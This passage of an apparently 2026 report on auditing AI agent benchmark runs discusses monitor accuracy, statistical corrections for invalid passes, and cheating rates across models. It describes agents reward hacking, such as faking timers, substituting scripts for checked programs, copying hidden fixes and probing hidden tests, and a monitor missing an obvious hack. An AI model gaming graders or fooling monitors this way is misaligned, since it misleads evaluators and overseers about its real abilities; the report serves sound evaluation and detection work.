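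The examples in MALT may not be typical. Some were included because they had odd scores, telltale words or suspicious classifier results, so hacks without these signs were less likely to be included. METR says the dataset has few natural examples, with little variety, and that models might hide their behaviour better if they learned to. It concludes that doing well on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. MALT also counts failed attempts, so the 87% isn't directly the share of invalid passes the monitor would catch.

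Monitors also missed some blatant cases. One agent, asked to speed up a program, replaced the clock so that the scorer measured only a thousandth of the real time. A comment in its code described this as a trick to shrink the time the scorer sees. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and reported that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

Auditors may be able to detect reward hacking even when they can't see a model's reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning from the monitor, detection changed little, probably because a hack has to appear in the agent's code or commands. But METR had few hacking runs with visible reasoning, so this comparison is weak evidence.

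### Tests on more benchmarks

Screens did worse in a broader test. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built four screens and compared them with human grades. The most relevant one flags runs in which the agent had information that let it pass without doing the task. The researchers applied it to 1,081 runs, including failures, and people graded 333 of them.

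| Screen for access to the answer | Real cases caught | False alarms among clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 42% | 5% |
| Average of their grades, rounded down | 39% | 4% |
| Flag if either model does | 75% | 20% |

The last two rows show the trade-off behind CAISI's averaging. Requiring broad agreement keeps false alarms low but misses most real cases. Accepting either model's flag catches nearly twice as many real cases but raises false alarms fivefold. An auditor able to check many false alarms would do better with the second rule.

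Many of the errors came from misinterpreting the benchmark. In τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, a simulated customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the service agent replied with the order number. GPT-5.4 classified the reply as a leaked answer, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly classified it as ordinary customer service. The screens also flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench, where looking for restricted information is part of the task.

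Even so, the screens found real faults. Some CORE-Bench tasks ask the agent to run a study's code and report the label of a line on the resulting graph. GPT-5.4 read the label in the plotting script instead of running the code. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found Django's own fix in the project's history and reproduced it, including the comments.

Mohl and colleagues made only a modest effort to improve their prompts, and they call the results a lower bound. However, the people who graded the test runs could see the screens' output. If that influenced their grades, the real agreement between the human grades and the screens is lower than it looks.

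Long runs are harder to screen than short ones. *RH-Detect* (2026) pooled several collections of examples and reported a best overall AUROC of 0.962, almost the same as METR's. But the four strongest judges were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two collections of long tool-using runs, than on the other open-ended sources, so evaluators of agents should not rely on the pooled figure.

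The least favourable result comes from *BenchShield* (2026), in which a model saw the task, the transcript and the outcome, but not the grader's code or the records of how the run earned its reward. The model missed 65% of reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. *BenchShield* concludes that transcripts alone don't carry enough information. Both error rates are worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so something in the transcripts probably also misled the model, such as attempted exploits that never affected the grade. An auditor can supply some of the missing information by adding the grader's code and the container's configuration to the prompt.

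Screens are much better at recognising open behaviour, such as refusals, than at identifying invalid passes. In Dubois and colleagues' example, a screen for refusals on hacking tasks agreed with a researcher's four-way labels 99.0% of the time. A refusal is usually clear from the text, but deciding whether a pass is invalid may require knowing what the task was meant to test.

### Why most flags can be wrong

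A screen with METR's accuracy would still raise mostly false alarms if few passes were invalid. Suppose 2% of 1,000 passes are invalid, and the screen catches 85% of invalid passes and wrongly flags 5% of valid ones. It would flag 17 of the 20 invalid passes and 49 of the 980 valid ones, so only about a quarter of its 66 flags would be correct.

The same screen looks much better when invalid passes are more common:

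| Passes that are invalid | True flags per 1,000 passes | False flags per 1,000 passes | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| 2% | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 10% | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| 30% | 255 | 35 | 88% |

An evaluator who publishes the share of flagged runs as the share of invalid passes would therefore report 6.6% when the true share is 2%. If 30% of passes were invalid, the same mistake would matter little, because the screen would flag 29% of all passes.

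The screen is still very useful when only 2% of passing runs are invalid. People who read the 66 flagged runs find 17 invalid passes. They would have to read about 850 randomly chosen runs to expect to find that many. Of the 934 runs the screen clears, only 3 are invalid.

When invalid passes are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct far more than catching more invalid passes does. If the screen in the example caught every invalid pass instead of 85% of them, the share of correct flags would rise from 26% to 29%. If it still caught 85% but its false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 63%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about online content that breaks a platform's rules.

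### Estimating the true share from the flags

If an evaluator knows how often a screen errs, the flag rate can be converted into an estimate of the invalid-pass share. Let p be that share, c the proportion of invalid passes that the screen catches, and a its false-alarm rate. The share of all passes that it flags, F, is:

F = pc + (1 − p)a

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests and which Lee and colleagues apply to language-model judges:

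p = (F − a) / (c − a)

In the example, F is 6.6%, a is 5% and c is 85%. The estimate is 1.6 / 80 = 2%, which is the correct share.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. A rate of 4% gives an estimate of 3.2%, 6% gives 0.8%, and 7% gives a negative number. An error in the catch rate matters much less, since assuming 75% instead of 85% gives 2.3%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the evaluator would need about 1,800 runs already known to be valid, and METR had 1,014.

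The number of false alarms also varies by chance. Even if both error rates were known exactly, the 95% range for the estimate from these 1,000 passes would be about 0.3% to 3.7%.

With only 66 flagged runs, people can read them all. They find 17 invalid passes and divide by 0.85 to account for those the screen missed, which gives an estimate of 20. This calculation doesn't use the false-alarm rate, so it avoids the largest source of error. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful with 100,000 runs and 6,600 flags, which are too many to read.

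The correction fails when the screen is little better than chance, because c − a is then close to zero. Mohl and colleagues' screen for broken tools, run with Sonnet 4.6, caught 17% of real cases and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. The difference is only 9 percentage points, so an error of one point in the flag rate would move the estimate by about 11 points.

The correction can't give an informative estimate when the screen flags nothing. This happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, where the judge caught only about a fifth of known problem patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. A negative estimate is no more informative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. Such a zero means that the flags can't be distinguished from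 false alarms, and some of the runs may still be invalid.

Using one pair of error rates for several models is risky too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that sharing error rates assumes the judge behaves the same way on each model's work. If one agent announces that it is copying a fix and another copies one without comment, the screen will probably catch more of the first agent's invalid passes. The correction would then underestimate how many of the second agent's passes are invalid.

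### Checking what the screen missed

People who read only flagged runs can count false alarms but not misses, so they also have to read some unflagged runs. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs from each benchmark and weighted each run by the number of runs it represented, as in a stratified sample.

People confirmed 62 cases of access to the answer, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 52 of them, or 84%. Weighting lowered this catch rate to 70% because people had read a much smaller share of the unflagged runs, so each missed case counted for more.

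Finding enough real invalid passes is the hardest part of measuring a screen's catch rate. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 are needed to measure a catch rate of 85% to within 8.5 percentage points. If 2% of passes are invalid, people would have to read about 5,000 random passes to find that many. A small sample of cleared runs gives very weak evidence that the screen missed few invalid ones. If someone reads 60 of the 934 cleared runs in the earlier example and finds them all valid, as many as 5% of the 934, or about 47, could still be invalid, which is nearly three times the number that the screen caught.

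In Scale AI's validation, the judges matched the human verdict on all 31 runs for which the two human readers agreed on one of three labels. But the readers had cleared at most one of those runs, so the match provides almost no evidence about how many invalid passes remain among the thousands the judges cleared.

Evaluators can create extra cases, but these tend to be too easy or too hard. Mohl and colleagues put the solution where agents could reach it, but the agents often ignored it and did the work honestly, sometimes failing. When the researchers instead told agents to announce that they had the answer, the screens caught nearly all of them, but agents that really cheat rarely announce it. Invalid passes that people found in other ways, such as through a random sample or a tip from a user, are a better source of cases.

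Agreement between judges doesn't replace human labels. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. *BAITBENCH* also reports human labels for some runs, chosen largely because they were difficult. The two models agreed on 23 of the runs with a clear human label, and they were right on 18 of those. This sample is too hard to measure the models' general accuracy, but it shows that two models can make the same mistake.

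### When to validate again

A screen's measured accuracy applies only to the combination of model, prompt and benchmark it was measured on. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole validation when the screening model changes, even if the rubric stays the same. Mohl and colleagues' results support this. Two runs of their answer-access screen with GPT-5.4 agreed fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.74. When GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 screened for broken tools using identical prompts, their weighted kappa was only 0.18.

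Auditors also need to revalidate a screen for each new benchmark, as the confusion over τ²-bench's conversations shows, and for each new agent, which may cheat in ways that earlier agents did not. Inspect Scout, an open-source library for building screens, can compare a screen's output with stored human labels, such as those that CAISI keeps, each time the screen runs. This makes revalidation routine, provided that people keep adding recent cases to the stored set.

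*Transect*, which is built on Inspect Scout, helps with runs that are too long to check by hand. It puts a model's labels, the agent's actions and the work of sub-agents on one timeline, and records which model made each judgment. It also links each label to the part of the transcript it came from, so a reviewer can check the evidence for a doubtful label. The reviewer still has to decide whether the label is right.

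A screen's misses are hardest to measure when nobody has described that kind of invalid pass. Dubois and colleagues' screen for refusals at first had no rule for agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable or the container was broken. The researchers noticed these runs only while checking the screen against human labels, and then expanded the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

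Luo and colleagues report that their existing categories have covered most of the new exploits they found in later models. But judges who work from those categories are more likely to notice exploits that fit them, so the coverage may look higher than it is. Training a screen on known cases can make it worse at detecting other cases. In *RH-Detect*, a model trained on one of the benchmark's two tracks became almost perfect on that track and fell to about chance or below on the other.

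An "other" category gives a screen some chance of catching a cheat that isn't on its list. Evaluators can also run a second screen with no list, in which the language model is asked only where the accepted result came from and whether the agent did the work. People should still read a few unflagged passes from every new model without the rubric, because a reader who only checks for known cheats can miss a new one as easily as the screen can.

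## How often audited passes have proved invalid

Auditors have reported shortcuts in as few as 0.7% of runs and as many as 73% of passed tasks. Much of this range comes from differences in how they chose the runs and what they counted. Much of the rest comes from how easily agents could reach an answer.

Two of the audits in the table below are new to this report. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark of very long programming jobs. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested which tasks allowed cheating by telling agents to cheat.

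| Study | Runs audited | What the auditors counted | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | o3 on HCAST | Reward hacking, including failed attempts | All runs | 0.7% |
| METR, 2025 | o3 on RE-Bench | Reward hacking, including failed attempts | All runs | 30.4% |
| CAISI, 2025 | o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified | Passes from removing checks or handling test cases specially | 498 tasks | 1.0% |
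| AISI, 2026 | 475 for each of five models | Attempts to cheat | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Desai and colleagues | All 1,300 | Attempted exploits | All runs | 13.8% |
| Desai and colleagues | All 1,300 | Exploits that earned a pass | All runs | 0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 3,810 passing runs | Violations | Passed tasks, matched between models | 0% to 73% |
| *BenchShield* | 456 selected runs | Reward hacking, including failed attempts | The selected runs | 69% |
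| Zeng and colleagues | 4,848 passing runs by agents told to cheat | Hacks | Passing runs | 75% |
| Zeng and colleagues | The same runs | Tasks with at least one hack | 1,860 tasks | 22% |

Of these, only the figures from Luo and colleagues come close to measuring the share of passes that were invalid when agents had not been told to cheat. Jain's 63% on SWE-bench Pro is a similar measure.

### Scale AI's comparison of model generations

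Luo and colleagues took their 3,810 passing runs from evaluation records that Scale AI had kept. The runs form 29 groups, each covering one Anthropic or OpenAI model on one of five benchmarks. For three of the benchmarks, they used every public task. For SWE-bench Pro, they used a stratified sample of the 731 public tasks, with 70 for Anthropic's models and 104 for OpenAI's.

The OpenAI sample is probably not typical of the benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks with one attempt per task, although the best score OpenAI had reported on the full public set was about 80%. The tasks were probably ones that both models had already passed. The two models can still be compared on these tasks, but the rates can't be used to estimate what share of passes on the whole benchmark are invalid.

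Models pass different tasks, and some tasks make an answer easy to find, so the researchers compared each company's models on tasks they had all passed. The newest models passed fewer tasks, so their rates are based on slightly smaller sets.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks compared | Violations | All unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 73% |
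| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |

The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is too large to be luck. The 95% intervals are 15% to 38% for Opus 4.7 and 60% to 84% for Fable 5. The true rise may be larger, because Opus 4.7's extra attempts gave it more chances to have a task counted as a violation. Fable 5 had violations on 11 of the 12 tasks where Opus 4.7 had them, and on 25 others, including many that Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation.

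Violations rose from 2% to 68% between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, but unearned passes, shown in the last column, rose only from 30% to 70%. GPT-5.1 Codex had 29 passes that the judges called unearned without finding enough evidence of deliberate exploitation. The last column is the better guide to how far a score is inflated, although the unearned label also covers some valid passes.

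### Why the newest models' rates fell

Part of the fall from 73% to 11% comes from a change in which tasks are counted. A run that Fable 5 passes by copying a fix counts as a violation, but if Fable 5.1 doesn't copy the fix and can't write one, its run fails and the task is left out of its rate. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those 13.

Luo and colleagues checked this by recalculating Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had also passed. Fable 5 had violations on 24 of them, or 67%, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1. The selection effect therefore explains only about 7 points of the original 62-point drop.

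Counting every task attempted avoids the problem. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks, but 39 of those passes included violations, which leaves 13 without one. Fable 5.1 passed 36, of which 4 included violations, which leaves 32. The benchmark score fell from 74% to 51% while the number of passes without a violation more than doubled. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the newer model was worse at repairing software.

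Selection matters less for OpenAI's models. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra failed only 8 of the 104, so Astra must have passed at least 63 of those 71 without the judges finding a violation. Most of the tasks where Sol had violations could apparently be solved without a lookup, unless Astra had memorized the fixes in training.

Even so, Luo and colleagues do not credit better alignment for the fall. An agent can look up a fix only if the container holds the project's later history or the network is open. The researchers kept these settings from the original evaluations, where they differed between groups. Most of the fall was in one category, unauthorised use of reference solutions and other hidden answers. Across all five benchmarks, the judges assigned that category 33 times for Fable 5 and 7 times for Fable 5.1, and 84 times for Sol and once for Astra. These counts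 would fall whether the models had stopped looking for answers or the answers were no longer available.

A change in behaviour probably explains some of the fall for OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's own tests, which gave Sol and Astra the same opportunities to misbehave, Astra misbehaved far less. An evaluator could find out how much of the fall comes from behaviour by running the newer models in containers known to include the later history, with the same network access that the older models had. If the newer models still ignored the fixes, missing answers could not explain the fall.

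### The same model on different benchmarks

The violation rate depends at least as much on the benchmark as on the model:

| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 73.5% | 11.1% | 68.3% | 0% |
| SWE Atlas TW | 10.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 9.5% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% |
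| MCP Atlas | 0% | 0.3% | Not included | 0% |

SWE-bench Pro accounts for about 14% of the passed tasks in the study but 138 of the 196 violations. Across all the tasks each model passed, the violation rate is 30% on SWE-bench Pro and 2% on the other four benchmarks combined. The judges found no violations by Fable 5 in 295 matched tasks on MCP Atlas, so the 73% figure does not describe its general tendency to cheat.

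A low violation rate doesn't guarantee that the passes are valid. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 had violations on only 2 of 21 matched tasks, but the judges called its passes on another 8 unearned, for a total of 10 tasks (48%). With so few tasks, each verdict changes the rate by almost five percentage points.

### Attempts and successes

AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat in its hacking tests, and used a language-model monitor to look for attempts. It ran each model 475 times, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder gives the rates of attempted cheating as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

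The differences between the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, unless the attempts were concentrated on a few tasks. AISI calls all the rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

To work out what share of passes are invalid from the rate of cheating attempts, an auditor must know which attempts succeeded. Suppose a model passes 238 of 475 runs and tries to cheat in 60. Cheating could invalidate anywhere from none of the passes, if every attempt failed, to 25% of them, if every attempt produced a pass. AISI's published capability results may contain few or no invalid passes because of its manual reviews, even if one run in eight included an attempt.

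*SWE-Marathon* shows that agents can attempt exploits far more often than they succeed. The benchmark gives agents two to ten hours for each of 20 jobs, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the messaging program Slack. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every job. They audited all 1,300 runs, both passes and failures, with the help of a language model that scored each run's suspiciousness from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken a first step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader, and 0.85 meant that its submitted work contained a deliberate bypass.

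The agent took at least that first step in 13.8% of runs and submitted a bypass in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted bypasses earned a pass. Before accepting each job, the benchmark's designers had an agent search it for exploits and revised the job if the agent found one. They also restricted network access on some jobs and checked for exploits during and after the runs.

The result is strong evidence that a well-defended test can stop the exploits its auditors recognise. With no successes in 132 attempts, the upper limit on the success rate of such exploits is about 2.3%. But an exploit that fooled both the grader and the auditors would look like an ordinary pass, so finding no successful exploits doesn't establish that every pass was valid. Desai and colleagues say their audit can't catch behaviour that leaves no trace.

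In a separate analysis, *SWE-Marathon* classified 526 failed runs by cause and attributed 15.4% to reward hacking. The paper therefore gives rates of 15.4%, 13.8%, 10.2% and 0%, and anyone quoting one needs to say what it measures.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented 2 successful and 16 failed attempts, so counting all attempts instead of only successes makes the total nine times as high.

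Attempt rates also don't rank models consistently across evaluations. On *SWE-Marathon*, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its runs and Opus 4.7 in only 0.5%. In AISI's tests, their attempt rates were 11.4% and 9.1%, a difference that chance could explain. Opus 4.7 had violations on 24% of the matched tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is also mixed. AISI found no clear trend. Rogero notes that Cursor's audit and *ImpossibleBench* generally found more cheating by more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models in Cursor's audit and Claude models in *ImpossibleBench*. SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

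### Complete and selected sets of runs

The 69% in *BenchShield* comes from runs that its researchers selected from a much larger pool. They started with more than 31,000 public runs, nearly all from the benchmarks SkillsBench and ClawsBench. They kept 456 runs that had complete records, of which 383 came from checks by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3. Three people reviewed each of these 456 runs, and the final labels marked 314 as reward hacking.

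Those labels may well be right, but 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The collection includes both exploits that somebody prompted the agents to find and ones that arose naturally. It also counts failed attempts, and the original records rarely show whether an attempt affected the grade.

SkillsBench shows how much the choice of runs affects the measured rate. *BenchShield* included 55 of its 23,648 runs and labelled 48 of them (87%) as reward hacking. If all the other runs were honest, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 0.2%. Nobody adjudicated those runs for this study, so the true rate could be far higher than 0.2% or far lower than 87%. *BenchShield* treats its 69% as confirming the scale of the problem, but a selected set of runs cannot confirm that.

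A collection like this is much more useful for studying how cheating happens. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success at 76%, usually after legitimate work.

In contrast, Desai and colleagues audited every run of their benchmark, and Luo and colleagues judged every passing run in their groups. A complete audit avoids this kind of selection, but its results apply only to the tasks and settings the evaluators chose.

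### Agents told to cheat

Zeng and colleagues tested which of 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks could be passed without being solved. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for shortcuts, but did not let them see the grader's code. The agents passed in 4,848 runs, and a language-model judge classified 3,632 of those, or 75%, as hacks. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed hack and found no false alarms.

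One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. The grader checked this by running a standard program that lists the sizes. One agent replaced that program with a script that printed the three sizes. Other agents installed empty packages with the right names or started a dummy process that looked like the real display.

The 75% is weak evidence of how agents behave under ordinary instructions, because these agents were told to cheat. The more useful result is that 409 tasks (22%) could be beaten this way. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the figure was 47 of 89 tasks (53%). Luo and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents that were not told to cheat had violations on 0% to 13% of matched tasks. The benchmark versions and models differ, but the contrast suggests that agents often don't use an available exploit.

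*BenchShield* includes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. The hidden answers were available in a public repository. One accepted run matched the records using the data provided, while another downloaded the answers and copied them. Instructing an agent to cheat would show only that cheating was possible, and an auditor would still have to read both runs to learn which pass was valid.

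Counting hacked runs gives a different result from counting hacked tasks. The 3,632 hacks in these attacks came from only 409 tasks, or about nine per task. Suppose an agent hacks one leaky task in all ten of its runs and honestly passes nine other tasks once each. Hacks then make up 53% of its passing runs but affect only 10% of its passed tasks. The share of runs is the right figure for correcting a score based on those runs, while the share of tasks better indicates how much of the benchmark needs repair.

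Telling agents not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent it. In 2025, METR added different instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated, and counted how often its first response described a plan to reward hack. Rogero reports a rate of 80% with both the original prompt and a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designers probably intended. METR ran each version 20 times, so the difference is only three runs and could easily be due to chance. On other tests, including *ImpossibleBench*, wording made a very large difference. Evaluators therefore need to publish the exact instructions with any cheating rate.

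### Access to the grader and the internet

The table's figure for o3 on RE-Bench, 30.4%, comes from Luo and colleagues and is far above o3's rate on HCAST. METR thought that seeing RE-Bench's scoring function might have made it easier for o3 to bypass the function, and might also have prompted it to try.

Zeng and colleagues later tested part of this explanation more directly. They told three models to attack 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, first without access to the grader's code and then with it. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded on the original tasks:

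| Model | Without the grader's code | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% |

Agents can beat a test more easily when they can see the grader. The experiment can't show whether seeing the grader also makes them more likely to try, because these agents were told to beat the test.

Agents can find correct answers on the internet or in a project's history, and even a perfect grader would accept them. CAISI found only a handful of such cases in 2025, and the Cybench passes that relied on published walkthroughs required internet access. Rates were much higher on SWE-bench Pro in 2026, where the containers often held the answer, so agents didn't need to download it.

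Newer models may be better at finding answers than those of 2025, but the tests, the auditors' methods and the agents' access changed at the same time, so the older figures are weak evidence that models cheated far less then. METR's own results vary widely even among recent models and tests. Rogero reports that METR found Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming jobs. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. That comparison is more informative than comparing Sol with o3's 0.7%, because METR at least kept the harness the same.

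## Correcting the score and repairing the test

After an audit finds invalid passes, evaluators can count them as failures, discard them, leave them in the score, or close the loophole and run the tasks again. These choices can give very different scores.

### The four choices

Let N be the number of runs, P the number of passes and I the number of invalid passes. The first three choices give these scores:

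- counted as failures: (P − I) / N
- discarded: (P − I) / (N − I)
- left in: P / N

The fourth score comes from new runs, so nobody can calculate it from the old ones.

Counting invalid passes as failures estimates how often the agent does the task by permitted means while a shortcut is available. The estimate is useful to someone who plans to use the agent where similar shortcuts exist, but it tends to understate what the agent can do, because an agent that copied a fix might have been able to write one itself.

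Discarding invalid passes gives an estimate of how often the agent succeeds when it doesn't take a shortcut. That equals its general success rate only if the tasks in the discarded runs were about as hard as the rest. If the agent takes shortcuts mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the corrected score will be too high.

A score that includes invalid passes estimates how often the grader accepts the agent's work, regardless of how the agent got it accepted. Few readers want to know this, and most assume that a published score measures something more useful.

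A rerun estimates how often the agent solves the tasks once the known shortcut is gone. That rate is usually closest to what the test's designers wanted to measure, but a rerun requires the most resources and can introduce new problems.

The choice matters little when invalid passes are rare. For an agent that passes 320 of 500 runs, the scores would be:

| Invalid passes | Counted as failures | Discarded | Left in |
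|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.0% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| 32 | 57.6% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 44.0% | 55.0% | 64.0% |

If agents rarely break the rules, CAISI suggests finding the affected runs by hand and discarding them. If agents break the rules on many tasks, it suggests adding a language-model judge to the scoring system and marking those runs as failures. Discarding runs and marking them as failures give nearly the same score when there are 5 invalid passes, but the scores differ by 11 points when there are 100, so the evaluator has to say which method was used.

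### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the first three choices can differ. METR reports a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it should complete successfully half the time. The paper estimated this at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

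To calculate it, METR pays experts to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the task's length for people and h is the agent's time horizon, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

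On one task, METR found, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
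| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even the first interval is wide by METR's standards, since METR (2026) had estimated its usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models.

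After discarding the cheating runs, METR had no data on several long tasks, which is why the estimate is so uncertain. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, discarding those runs removes the task. The suite had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder reported that only 5 of its 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

An invented example shows why those few tasks matter so much. Suppose an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks. Many different curves fit that result:

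| β | Time horizon | Predicted success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 hours | 50% |
| 0.25 | 256 hours | 67% |

The curves agree on one-hour tasks, so more one-hour tasks would not help the evaluator choose between them. On five 16-hour tasks with six runs each, the agent would pass about 15 of the 30 runs if its horizon were 16 hours and about 20 if it were 256 hours. Changing the verdict on one task's six runs could therefore move the estimate from one horizon to the other. If the evaluator discards the 16-hour tasks, almost nothing is left to show where the curve falls below 50%.

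The 11.3-hour figure uses all the runs, but it counts every task on which Sol cheated as one it couldn't do. If Sol could have done some of them honestly, the figure is too low. The 270-hour figure counts every exploit as proof of skill at the task. It is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls measurements from its tasks unreliable.

The choice also affects Sol's ranking. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, so Sol ranks below it on the first estimate and above it on the other two.

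When its main measurement failed, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was reasonable, although a developer's benchmark scores can contain invalid passes too. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

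*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents newer measurements for METR. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, METR can lose a few and still estimate where the curve falls.

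### Why a rerun matters

METR's June post gave no estimate from a rerun with the loopholes closed. Jain did such a rerun at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, after auditing Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting (Opus 4.8 Max) on SWE-bench Pro.

A language-model auditor examined 731 runs, apparently one for each of the benchmark's public tasks. It received the problem statement and the full transcript but was not told whether the run had passed, so the grade couldn't influence its verdict. It found that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of passing runs. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

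Opus 4.8 Max had scored 87.1%, or about 637 passes. If the model retrieved the fix in 63% of those, about 401 passes were invalid, leaving about 236. Jain then closed the main routes to the fixes and ran the benchmark again.

| Treatment of the retrieved fixes | Score |
|---|---|
| Left in | 87.1% |
| Counted as failures | About 32% |
| Passes that retrieved the fix discarded | About 71% |
| Routes closed and tasks rerun | 73.0% |

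The 32% greatly understates the model's ability to repair software. In the rerun, the model solved about 534 tasks. At most 330 of these were tasks it hadn't originally passed by retrieving the fix, so it must have solved at least 204 of the other 401. It could therefore do at least half of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer.

Discarding gave nearly the same score as the rerun, but partly by luck. The agent also retrieved fixes in some runs that failed, and an evaluator who discards passing runs with lookups should arguably discard those too. Jain found lookups on the public web in 57% of all runs and lookups in the project's git history in 9%. Removing every such run would leave between 249 and 314 runs, depending on how much the two groups overlap, and the score would be between 75% and 95%.

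For the rerun, Jain's harness deleted each project's history before the agent started and replaced it with a single saved version. It restored the original history only for grading. It also blocked internet access, except to a list of registries from which the agent could install software packages.

Most of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost when the internet was blocked probably came from fixes it could no longer find online. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point under the same restrictions, which is some evidence that they don't make it much harder for an agent to solve the tasks itself.

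The 73.0% score may still be slightly too high. Package registries can hold later releases of the software being repaired, and Poolside's agents had tried to download such releases. Jain measured the effect of the restrictions by the change in scores and reported no second audit of the new runs.

### Repairing a task and testing the repair

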